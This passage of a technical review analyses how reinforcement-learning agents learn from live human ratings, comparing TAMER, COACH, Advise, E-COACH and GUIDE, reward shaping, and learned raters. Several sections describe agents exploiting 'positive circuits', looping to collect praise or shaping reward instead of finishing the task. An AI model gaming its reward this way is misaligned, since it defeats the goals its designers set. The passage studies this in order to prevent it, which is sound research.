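| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

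Participants tended to praise the step when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed clearly from each of the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Ratings varied widely within each group, and the average rating for dogs that had been bad was only just significantly above zero. Still, a single fixed score for that step can't account for the difference between the groups.

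### COACH: the rating as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people rate an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the current policy π picks each action. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else, so these values stay the same. A rater who scores by advantage would give these ratings as the agent improves:

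| What the agent does in this state | $V$ | Worst action | Middling action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each action a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Nearly always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The rater praises the middling action while it is better than what the agent usually does, and punishes it once the agent usually does better. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the agent adopts it, which matches how trainers taper off their praise.

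Reinforcement learning already has an update that uses advantages, called the policy gradient. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the advantage and the actor shifts its probabilities accordingly. COACH puts the person's rating *f* in the critic's place. Without the delay and the fading trace described earlier, its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

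COACH has no model of the rater and no critic. If the ratings equal the true advantages, this update leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

The rater doesn't need to get the zero point right, because adding the same amount to the rating of every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged. The extra pushes towards each action cancel out when the agent samples actions from its policy. But the rater does need a rough idea of what that policy is. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that people can only estimate it by watching the agent, and an observer may get the wrong impression from a few lucky runs.

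The dog experiment fits the advantage account only partly. When an alright dog takes its usual detour again, the advantage of that step is zero, yet participants gave it an average of −18.3. The advantage would also be lower for a formerly good dog than for an alright one, but the formerly good dog's average rating was higher, though not significantly. Perhaps participants were punishing the alright dog for ignoring two rounds of correction, or perhaps they compared the step partly with the dog's habits and partly with the route they wanted. The experiment is good evidence against a fixed score and weaker evidence that people rate by advantage.

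### What the TurtleBot forgot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on their TurtleBot, which could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, or stay put. One of the researchers acted as trainer and taught it five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time to check that it worked:

- approaching a ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding from the ball, by backing off when it was near and turning away when it was far
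- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

With TAMER, the robot learned only the first three behaviours. For the back-and-forth task, the trainer first taught the robot how to behave around each object separately. By the time it had learned about the cylinder, it had forgotten some of what it knew about the ball, and it drifted off course. TAMER also failed on the last behaviour, which the trainer taught using the ball as a lure. MacGlashan and colleagues expected this because TAMER has no way to reward a long run of past decisions.

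A simple case shows why TAMER forgets. The robot was to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught the first rule with many rapid presses, which add up to a large rating, and then taught the second rule with the cylinder alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and the robot then drove forward.

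For example, suppose TAMER predicts a rating of 8 for staying and 4 for driving forward when both objects are in view. The single press of praise is a rating of 1, so the model lowers its prediction for staying towards 1. Once that prediction drops below 4, driving forward has the higher predicted rating. In COACH, by contrast, any positive rating for staying makes staying more likely.

This case depends on ratings of very different sizes. A single +1 button wouldn't produce them if presses didn't add up, but a continuous scale easily could. A rater whose mouse drifts from 0.9 down to 0.3 as the agent becomes reliable is still expressing approval, but TAMER would treat the 0.3 as a worse score.

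The robot study is a demonstration and can't show which method is better. The trainer had helped to design COACH and used training strategies that suited it. The comparison also has no success rates, and the robot's visual input consisted of image features that the researchers had designed by hand for the ball and the cylinder.

### Deep COACH

Deep COACH, the version for agents that see images, has a frozen encoder like Deep TAMER's. Arumugam and colleagues trained the encoder on 10,000 images from an agent acting at random and put a small network on top. The replay buffer stores windows of up to ten steps of experience, each ending in a rating. For each update, the system draws 16 windows, computes the fading trace for each and averages the results. The trace fades so fast that a decision three steps before the latest one gets only 4% as much weight.

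Replaying old ratings is awkward for COACH because the agent's policy has changed since the person gave them. Deep COACH therefore weights each old decision by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent made it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent chooses an action, but not for changes in the rater's opinion. If the rater praised a middling action early in training, the buffer still holds that praise even when the same rater would now punish the action. The ratio makes the old praise count for less if the agent has become less likely to choose the action.

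The other addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly. Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, since random choices would make its behaviour hard to judge. If that action has a probability of 40% and the next has 35%, a few ratings can reverse their order. If the first has 99%, the rater may press the button many times without seeing any change. Arumugam and colleagues saw this second problem with ordinary COACH, which used a linear model on top of the same encoder. It sometimes settled on one action, and no number of ratings could change its choice.

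In Minecraft, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned within a few episodes to walk to a gold block, while COACH failed to do so reliably. In the second task, patrolling the edge of the room, only Deep COACH circled steadily. Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also lapsed but nearly always recovered. These results come from five trials of one task and three of the other. The trainers rated less often as Deep COACH improved, as the advantage account predicts, but they had helped design the system and knew that account.

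### Advise: the rating as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), argued that a rating is best used as a label on the action. In their method, Advise, the person marks an action as right or wrong, and each label is correct with probability *C*. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the labels are independent and the odds start out even, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right:

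$$P_{\text{rater}}(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* at 0.8, one "right" label gives 80% and three give 98%. One "right" and one "wrong" label cancel out, leaving 50%. With *C* at 0.5, the labels are random, so the result is always 50%.

The agent meanwhile learns its own probability for each action from the task reward. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017), which builds on this approach, the agent multiplies this probability by the one from the ratings, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent's own probabilities are 60% for turning right and 40% for turning left, and the rater has labelled a left turn correct once and a right turn incorrect once. The products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for left and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for right, so the agent goes left about 73% of the time.

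The ratings never enter the task reward, so nobody has to decide how many points a label is worth. The rater can also safely stop praising a well-learned action, because its tally then stays the same. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that a tally of labels is effectively a value. That description is fair, but unlike a value in TAMER, the tally can't fall because someone praised the action too weakly.

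Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated labels. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Advise did better than other methods because it accounted for inconsistent feedback, and that a later study confirmed the approach with human trainers.

Advise can average out random mistakes, but the dog experiment suggests that people's "mistakes" can be systematic. At least half of the participants with a formerly bad dog praised the first step of a detour. If they had been labelling actions for Advise, each extra label would have raised its estimate of the probability that the detour was the best route. Right-or-wrong labels also discard the size of a rating, so 0.2 and 0.9 on GUIDE's scale would both count as "right".

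A tally also needs the same state to come up repeatedly, which rarely happens when states are images. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the tally with a neural network that estimates whether an action is right, given that the labels may be wrong. In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average across several settings.

### E-COACH and the conditions for convergence

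A designer rarely knows in advance which kind of rating a trainer will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) looked for one update that would work for three kinds of rating: the task's immediate reward for the step, the action's advantage, and a label of 1 if the action matches what the trainer would do and 0 if not.

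Their algorithm, E-COACH, changes COACH in two ways. The trace doesn't fade during an episode, and each update shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^t$, where *t* is the number of steps since the episode began. Adding up the updates over an episode gives a total change of

$$\alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\left( f_t + \gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \cdots \right)$$

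where $f_t$ is the rating for step *t*. Each decision therefore gets credit for all the ratings from that step on, with later ones discounted.

If the ratings are immediate rewards, the bracket is the return, and E-COACH is on average the same as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. If they are advantages, the later terms average to zero, because a policy's advantages average to zero over the actions it chooses. Only $f_t$ remains, which again gives the policy gradient. If they are labels, an agent that always matches the trainer collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$, and any mismatch removes a term, so the trainer's policy is the best one.

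The proofs need conditions that no live session fully meets. The person has to rate every step by one of the three formulas, without delay or error. γ must be below 1 if the task has no end. Strictly, the sum above also requires that the policy barely changes within an episode. Even then, E-COACH is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall although better policies lie nearby. Shah and colleagues show that a policy close to the best one for the labels is also close to the best one for the task, but they assume without proof that E-COACH gets that close.

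They also argue that the original COACH can converge to the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going right gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going left gives 4 and then 10 one step later. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH would choose it whatever γ is. This criticism applies fully only when COACH's trace doesn't fade. A trace that fades by a factor of γ per step discounts later ratings correctly and would fix the choice in this example.

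The drawback of the $\gamma^t$ factor is that it weakens later ratings. The TurtleBot makes about 30 decisions a second, so with γ at 0.99, a rating ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the effect of one at the start. Robots that make decisions this often would need a γ much closer to 1 or very short episodes.

Shah and colleagues also compared three algorithms in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where a program supplied perfect ratings. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats ratings as reward, did well with all three kinds of rating. TAMER did well with labels, failed with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages. In Find Treasure, for example, a rater who copied the task reward would give −1 to nearly every step, which would leave TAMER no basis for choosing one action over another. This may not matter much in practice, since Shah and colleagues cite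 evidence that people rarely give such ratings.

### Matching the reading to the task

Predicting the score, as TAMER does, suits tasks in which the rater can judge an action's full consequences and keep to one standard. Bowling comes close, because each throw involves only a few decisions and the rater can see from the pins within seconds how good they were. This approach also produces a model of the rater, which can supply ratings after the person leaves. COACH has no such model, so its agent stops learning when the ratings stop.

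COACH is the better choice for teaching a behaviour in stages when there is no task reward, as with the TurtleBot. It needs an attentive trainer who keeps track of what the agent can already do, but the trainer can praise partial progress and withdraw the praise later without undoing anything. Advise suits tasks where most situations have a clearly right action and the agent can also learn from a task reward. It is a poor fit for Find Treasure, where the rater often doesn't know which corridor is right.

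Using ratings as reward makes most sense when the task has its own reward, even a rare one, and the rater can tell whether the agent is doing well but not which action is responsible. The agent then works out the long-term effects of its actions itself, but it may also learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect positive ratings.

A short pilot could show which assumption fits a group of raters. Each person would rate the same clip of middling behaviour at the start and end of a session in which the live agent improves. If the second rating is much lower, the person is judging by comparison, and a method designed for fixed scores will learn from contradictory data. This problem can also affect GUIDE, because its learned rater, like TAMER, assumes a fixed rule $H(s,a)$.

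## Adding ratings to the task reward

GUIDE turns each rating into a reward. It moves the rating back to the step it refers to, then adds it to whatever the task paid for that step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

In Find Treasure, a rating of +0.6 makes the total reward for an ordinary step 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and a rating of −0.6 makes it −1.6. The learning algorithm, DDPG, receives only these totals and learns a policy to maximise their discounted sum, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

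Zhang and colleagues chose addition because two rewards for the same step are easier to combine than a task reward and ratings treated as values, as in Deep TAMER. A predicted rating of 0.6 describes one move, while a value of 9 describes the total reward expected from then on, so there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also work with rewards from almost any source, so GUIDE could use DDPG unchanged.

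Adding the ratings to the task reward also lets the agent overcome a rater's mistake. Suppose a corridor leads to the treasure in four steps, but the rater expects a dead end and gives each step −0.5. Ignoring discounting, those steps bring 4 × (−1.5) + 10 = +4. Four steps down an empty corridor, which the rater likes and rates +0.5 each, bring −2. Once the agent has reached the treasure a few times, its critic can learn to prefer the first corridor. TAMER, which has only the ratings, would keep choosing the second. But until the agent first reaches the treasure, the corridors differ only in their ratings, which are higher for the empty one.

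Adding ratings to the task reward can let the rater accidentally override the task, because enough misplaced praise changes which behaviour earns the most total reward.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

This danger predates live ratings. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward without reaching the goal.

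A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that this leaves the best policies for the task unchanged, whatever numbers the designer picks. The proof is that the terms cancel. Over *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

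$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The first state doesn't depend on the policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the usual solution is to set Φ to 0 in every state that ends an episode. Otherwise the agent could gain extra reward by ending in one state rather than another.

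For example, suppose square B is closer to the treasure than square A, so B has a potential of 0.5 and A has a potential of 0. Stepping from A to B adds 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Stepping back subtracts 0.5, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.495, so the round trip gains nothing.

People's ratings don't have to balance like this. A rater might give +0.5 for the step forward and 0 for the step back, perhaps because the agent seemed to be looking around, and the agent would then gain extra reward from every round trip. The theorem also shows that no other form of extra reward for a move is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Ratings may still leave it unchanged in a given task, but this has to be checked.

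Bahrpeyma also points out that a safe extra reward isn't necessarily helpful. When training is short, preserving the best policy also isn't the only thing that matters. GUIDE's agents train for 20 minutes in the mazes and may never get close to the best policy, so a reward that slightly changes it could still help them.

The rater could put ratings into the safe form by indicating how promising the agent's current position is, instead of judging its moves. The system would use that number as Φ. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the form stays safe when Φ changes during training, so the rater's standards could drift, as long as the system used the same rating when the agent arrives at a position and when it leaves. A mouse left resting at 0.6 would then add 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 per step, instead of 0.6.

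The drawback is that the agent would learn from small changes in the mouse's position, and an unsteady hand could easily cause larger ones. There is also little experience to draw on, since none of the additive methods that Bahrpeyma compares adapts through live interaction with a trainer. The proof that one earlier method for turning advice into potentials was safe later turned out to be wrong.

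### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed that people's tendency to praise more than they criticize makes loops that earn net positive reward likely. They examined the ratings of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism overall, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

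Suppose an agent takes future ratings into account and its task ends at a goal. If the ratings around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can collect them again and again, but reaching the goal ends them. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With γ at 1, repeating the loop forever has infinite value, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. With γ at 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may still be more than the value of any route to the goal.

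This problem could explain why earlier systems gave little or no weight to later rewards. TAMER uses a γ of 0, and Knox and Stone found values from 0.7 to 0.9 in most other systems that learned from human reward. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13% of its weight. With the same γ in GUIDE's mazes, where a step lasts half a second, that reward keeps 98%.

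Knox and Stone first tested the idea on mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to build up speed. They used each of 19 models, one per trainer's ratings, as the only reward for new agents. Training lasted 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible final score, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with γ at 1, and all five were repeating a loop of movements. For every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode with γ at 1 than at 0, although it did worse at the task.

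The people whose ratings produced those models had rated TAMER agents, which ignore the future. They might have rated a far-sighted agent differently, so Knox and Stone ran a second experiment with live trainers. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to reach water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

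After exclusions, 42 people remained, with 7 to 10 in each group. The agents did worse as γ rose. The drop in performance between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 wasn't statistically significant, but the drops between 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

Trainers adapted to far-sighted agents by criticizing more. With γ at 0, all of them gave mostly praise, while at 0.99 and above most gave mostly criticism. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But half of the mostly critical trainers still left a positive circuit somewhere in the grid.

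Knox and Stone got better results when they repeated the experiment with 107 people and sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the water, instead of ending the task. Reaching the goal no longer ended the praise, so the agent had no reason to avoid it. Success no longer depended on γ as long as γ was below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the largest share of agents that reached the water five times.

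Far-sighted agents also learned more about the task. When Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. A low γ avoids positive circuits, but the agent tends to learn a route to the goal without learning what the goal is.

These results came from an agent that recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, which isn't possible when states are images. Knox and Stone also tried an agent that concentrated its calculations on squares near the robot. With this agent, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250 steps, even when the task didn't end at the goal. They attribute this to values starting at zero and ratings being mostly positive, which makes places the robot already knows look better than places it has never seen. GUIDE's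 agent also learns from the places it visits, but the penalty of 1 per step in Find Treasure should work against this effect.

### A loop in Find Treasure

The step penalty of −1 also protects GUIDE from positive circuits. Ratings range from −1 to +1, so each step before the agent reaches the treasure has a total reward between −2 and 0, and the agent can't gain reward by circling.

Knox and Stone had considered making all rewards negative but rejected the idea. An agent that receives only negative rewards learns to end the episode by any means, which is useful only if every ending is a success. Find Treasure meets that condition, because only the treasure ends an episode early. If the maze had a pit that ended the episode, an agent receiving constant negative ratings could get its highest total reward by jumping in.

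The time penalty of −1 per step is just large enough to offset the highest rating, +1. If a rater holds the mouse there, discounting is the agent's only reason to hurry. If an engineer multiplies the ratings by 3 to give them more weight beside the +10 for the treasure, a loop rated +0.5 earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 = +0.5 per step.

The table shows the discounted return from the start of an episode, assuming the rater gives every step +0.5 and time runs out after 30 steps. These figures were calculated for this report from GUIDE's reward rules and discount factor, not measured in an experiment.

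| What the agent does | Ratings as in GUIDE (−0.5 per step) | Ratings tripled (+0.5 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the treasure on step 12 | +3.3 | +14.6 |
| Circles until time runs out | −13.0 | +13.0 |
| Circles, then reaches the treasure on step 30 | −5.5 | +20.5 |
| Circles forever, with no time limit | −50 | +50 |

With GUIDE's actual ratings, going straight to the treasure is best. With tripled ratings and no time limit, circling is worth 50 and going straight to the treasure only 14.6. The 30-step limit reduces the value of circling to 13.0, slightly less than going straight to the treasure. But the agent still has an incentive to delay, because it would do even better by waiting near the treasure and taking it at the last moment. With tripled ratings, each step of delay is worthwhile whenever its rating is above about 0.37. The agent can't see a clock, so it might wait too long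 and miss the treasure.

The time limit also protects the agent only if the learning code treats a time-out as the end of the episode. Some programs treat it as an interruption and add the estimated value of what would have come next to the last step's reward. The critic then values the loop at about 50, as if it went on forever.

To work, a time limit has to be short compared with how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 30 steps of a steady reward are worth 26% of the same reward continuing forever, while 400 steps are worth 98%. This helps explain why the 400-step limit didn't solve the problem for the mountain-car agents.

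Because Find Treasure has a step penalty, a loop there gave a net positive reward only when the ratings were tripled, but many sparse tasks have no such penalty. If the maze gave +10 for the treasure and no other reward, a loop rated +0.5 would add +0.5 per step with GUIDE's ordinary ratings, and the right-hand column of the table would apply. Bowling has no step penalty either, but each game has exactly ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it to collect more praise.

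### Choosing a weight

A system can multiply the ratings by a weight *w* before adding them to the task reward. GUIDE uses a weight of 1. In a task with a step penalty, *w* times the highest possible rating should be no larger than the penalty, so the limit on *w* in Find Treasure is 1. Lower weights are safer, but they make the ratings harder to distinguish from errors in the critic's estimates.

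*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* tested five weights on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that an observer had noticed a mistake, and the total reward was

$$r = r^{\text{env}} + w\,(0.5 - p)$$

so confident detections of a mistake lowered the reward, and an undecided decoder added nothing. The task reward covered only success and collisions.

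| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 32 | 1.86 |

The success rates suggest that a moderate weight helps and a heavy one hurts, but the spreads are very large. If they describe variation between independent runs, the 15-point gap between 22% and 37% would need about 60 runs per setting to reach twice its standard error. Picking the best of five weights also biases the result upward. A second test provides somewhat stronger evidence. It repeated training at a weight of 0.3 with decoders for 12 people, five times each, and learning was faster than with the task reward alone for nearly all 12.

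As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the brain signals came from existing recordings rather than live feedback, so the results show only how an agent performs with a noisy signal at different weights.

The researchers suggest that the heaviest weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the arm too cautious. The low number of collisions fits that explanation, though collision counts varied even more than success rates. A positive circuit could produce similar results. If the decoder usually reported no mistake, each step would earn up to 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, so the arm could keep collecting reward by moving safely without finishing the task. Checking whether the failed episodes had unusually high totals of brain-signal reward could help distinguish the two explanations.

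### Influencing choices instead of rewards

Ratings can also guide an agent without becoming part of its reward. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) calls this value shaping, because it treats feedback as a preference between actions. It counts eight methods that Knox and Stone proposed for combining TAMER's model of the ratings, $\hat H$, with a task reward. Some alter the reward or the learned values, and others change only how the agent chooses actions.

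Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, reported that combining human feedback with the task reward beat both TAMER and ordinary reinforcement learning alone, in final performance and in total reward collected during learning. In these experiments, people finished training the agent before it began learning from the task reward.

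A follow-up, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2011), found that influencing the choice of action consistently worked better than altering the learning update. Of the two most effective methods, control sharing lets $\hat H$ pick the action some of the time. The other, action biasing, picks the action with the highest combined score:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\, Q(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a) \,\big]$$

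Here *Q* learns from the task reward alone, so it doesn't count future praise. Suppose an agent next to the treasure can take it now or circle for one step first, the rater would give +0.5 for either action, and *w* is 3. Counting only task rewards, taking the treasure is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and circling first is worth −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.9. Action biasing adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to both, so the agent takes the treasure. If the weighted ratings were part of the reward, taking the treasure would be worth 10.5 and circling first would be worth 0.5 + 0.99 × 10.5 = 10.9, so the agent would circle.

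The disadvantage of action biasing is that, as with TAMER, the rater has to judge each action by its long-term consequences. It is also less convenient in GUIDE's mazes, where the agent can't list every possible action and compare scores. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare action biasing with adding ratings to the task reward, so it isn't clear whether the older finding holds for agents that learn from images and choose from a continuous range of actions.

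### Fading out the ratings

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses a form of action biasing in which the ratings gradually lose their influence. It trains one network on the task reward and another on the ratings, as in Deep TAMER, and adds their outputs only when choosing an action. The weight on the ratings shrinks toward zero at every step, so they guide exploration early on, but the agent eventually pursues the task reward alone. This agent learned faster and reached better final performance than agents that used only the ratings, only the task reward, or the task reward with the ratings added to it.

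Poole and Lee caution that a program generated the ratings in this comparison by measuring distance, whereas people's ratings lean positive and change with the agent's behaviour. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well either method works when raters are generous with praise, which is the main danger of adding ratings to the reward.

Bahrpeyma explains that when ratings in the potential form are faded out, the weight has to multiply each potential at the time it applies, which gives $\gamma w_{t+1}\Phi(s') - w_t\Phi(s)$. If $w_t$ multiplies the whole difference instead, the potentials no longer cancel. An agent that enters a state while the weight is 1 and leaves after the weight has dropped to 0.9 would then lose only 90% of what it gained by entering.

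When an agent learns from stored experience, a stored total reward still reflects the weight used when the agent took the step, even if the weight has since changed. A system that stores the rating and the task reward separately can recalculate the total with the current weight each time it reuses the step.

The hardest choice is when to start lowering the weight on the ratings. If they fade before the agent has found the treasure, its only reward is −1 for every action. It would be safer to tie the schedule to success, for example by lowering the weight only after the agent has reached the treasure in half of its last 20 episodes. In their 2011 work, Knox and Stone varied the influence of the ratings across states and actions as well as over time, which let a trainer step in at any point during learning instead of only at the start.

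GUIDE keeps the ratings at full weight throughout training. In the automated phase, it adds the learned rater's predictions to the task reward, so the agent's final behaviour depends on how well that model has learned the person's judgement.

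## Training a model to take over from the rater

GUIDE trains its learned rater while the person is still watching. From the agent's latest images and action, the network outputs a predicted rating, $\hat H(s,a)$. For each rating *f* that the person gives, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

$$\left[\,f - \hat H(s,a)\,\right]^2$$

After ten minutes the person leaves, and the prediction takes the place of the rating in the agent's reward:

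$$r_t = \hat H(s_t,a_t) + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

The task reward continues as before.

### GUIDE's learned rater

A maze session yields about 1,200 rated samples, which is very few for a network that starts from raw images. GUIDE's learned rater shares an encoder with the actor and the critic. The encoder is a three-layer convolutional network that turns images into features, and the actor, critic and learned rater each add three layers of their own. Sharing helps somewhat because the encoder also learns from the task reward and from everything the agent does.

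The learned rater shares an encoder with the agent. If that encoder keeps changing as the agent learns after the person leaves, the rater's own layers receive different features for the same picture, and its rating of that picture can change even though nobody has retrained it. Freezing a copy of the encoder at the handover would prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did so.

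To prevent overfitting, they held out one trajectory in five and stopped training the learned rater when its error on those trajectories stopped improving. In a maze, that leaves about 960 samples for training and 240 for checking. The held-out trajectories need to be whole episodes because samples half a second apart look nearly the same. If one were used for training and its neighbour for checking, the network could get a low error by memorising.

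There is little published evidence that the learned rater works. Zhang and colleagues show its predictions for two four-step runs it had not trained on. In one, the agent reached its goal, and the predicted ratings were between +0.17 and +0.28. In the other, the hand-written dense reward was negative at three of the four steps, and the predictions were between −0.41 and −0.27. The signs are right in both cases, but the predictions hardly vary within a run, whereas one participant's ratings in another four-step example ranged from −0.61 to +0.61. If the predictions usually vary this little, the agent can learn from them that a run is going well but not which step made the difference. Two examples are too few to show whether this is typical, and Zhang and colleagues give no average error on the held-out data.

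### When to hand over

GUIDE switches from the human rater to the learned model after a set time. Because the model trains alongside the agent, it could take over at any point, so a system could instead wait until the model is ready.

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) proposes that a framework combining demonstrations, takeovers and ratings could switch between them whenever the agent's actions had a higher advantage than the person's, but leaves the idea for further study. This rule wouldn't work well for deciding when a learned model should replace the rater in GUIDE, because a rater who never touches the controls provides no actions to compare, and a skilled agent doesn't guarantee a good learned rater.

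A more direct test would be to have the learned rater score every step in the last two minutes of the human phase, without training on those steps, while the person's ratings still supply the reward. This would give 240 pairs of real and predicted ratings from the most recent version of the agent. GUIDE's held-out trajectories are a weaker test if they come from all parts of the session, because the learned rater will have to score an agent that performs better than it did for most of the human phase.

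The simplest way to check a learned rater is to compare its error with the error from always predicting the person's average rating. If the learned rater's error isn't smaller, its predictions are no use to the agent.

The learned rater's average rating should also match the person's. If the person now averages −0.1 and the learned rater averages +0.3 on the same steps, the agent's reward would rise by 0.4 per step at the handover without any change in its behaviour. In Find Treasure, that would offset 40% of the time penalty and weaken the agent's incentive to finish quickly.

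Finally, the predictions have to differ enough between actions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that a language model trained by policy gradient learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same reward to everything the language model is likely to write, even if it ranks the outputs correctly. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training, and the best one for one starting policy may be a poor choice for another.

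The proof doesn't cover DDPG, the algorithm GUIDE uses, but DDPG has a similar weakness. If the predicted rating is almost the same whatever the agent does, the critic's estimates, which train the actor, depend almost entirely on the task reward. Researchers could check for this by having the learned rater score several possible actions in each of a set of situations from the last minute of play, then comparing the differences between the scores with the rater's usual error.

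If the learned rater fails any of these checks, the person can keep rating for a few more minutes. If nobody is available to rate, the system can give the predictions less weight or gradually phase them out, as *DQN-TAMER* does.

### Why changing standards spoil the predictions

Squared error works well when the rater applies one standard throughout. When ratings of the same behaviour differ, their average minimises the squared error. If a rater gives exploration +0.6 early in the session and −0.2 late in the session, and the agent explores equally often in both periods, the network learns to predict about +0.2. It then gives exploration a positive reward throughout the automated phase, although the rater had begun to rate it negatively.

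Averaging can even reverse the order of two behaviours. Suppose the rater always thinks standing still is 0.5 worse than exploring, but lowers all ratings by 0.8 as their expectations rise:

| Behaviour | Early rating | Late rating | Prediction if both behaviours are equally common early and late | Prediction if 90% of standing still is early and 90% of exploring is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
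| Standing still | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.30 | +0.02 |

In the last column, the learned rater scores standing still higher than exploring. The figures are invented, but an improving agent tends to produce this pattern because it behaves badly mostly early on, when the human rater is generous, and well mostly later, when the rater is strict.

Inconsistent ratings also hurt agents that learn from them directly. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which trainers gave rewards of +0.5 or −0.5 to an actor-critic agent. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback, but its policies got worse as the feedback became less consistent.

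Ji and Chen looked for changes in raters' standards in the recordings from GUIDE's 50 participants. They used DINO, a pretrained image network, to turn each three-image sample into a list of features. They plotted the samples so that similar ones were close together, and coloured each by its rating. In the mazes, neighbouring samples often had very different ratings. The pattern was weaker in Bowling, where the scene changes little and each throw is short. For one participant, Ji and Chen also compared samples that looked almost identical but were at least 100 steps apart, and the ratings again differed widely.

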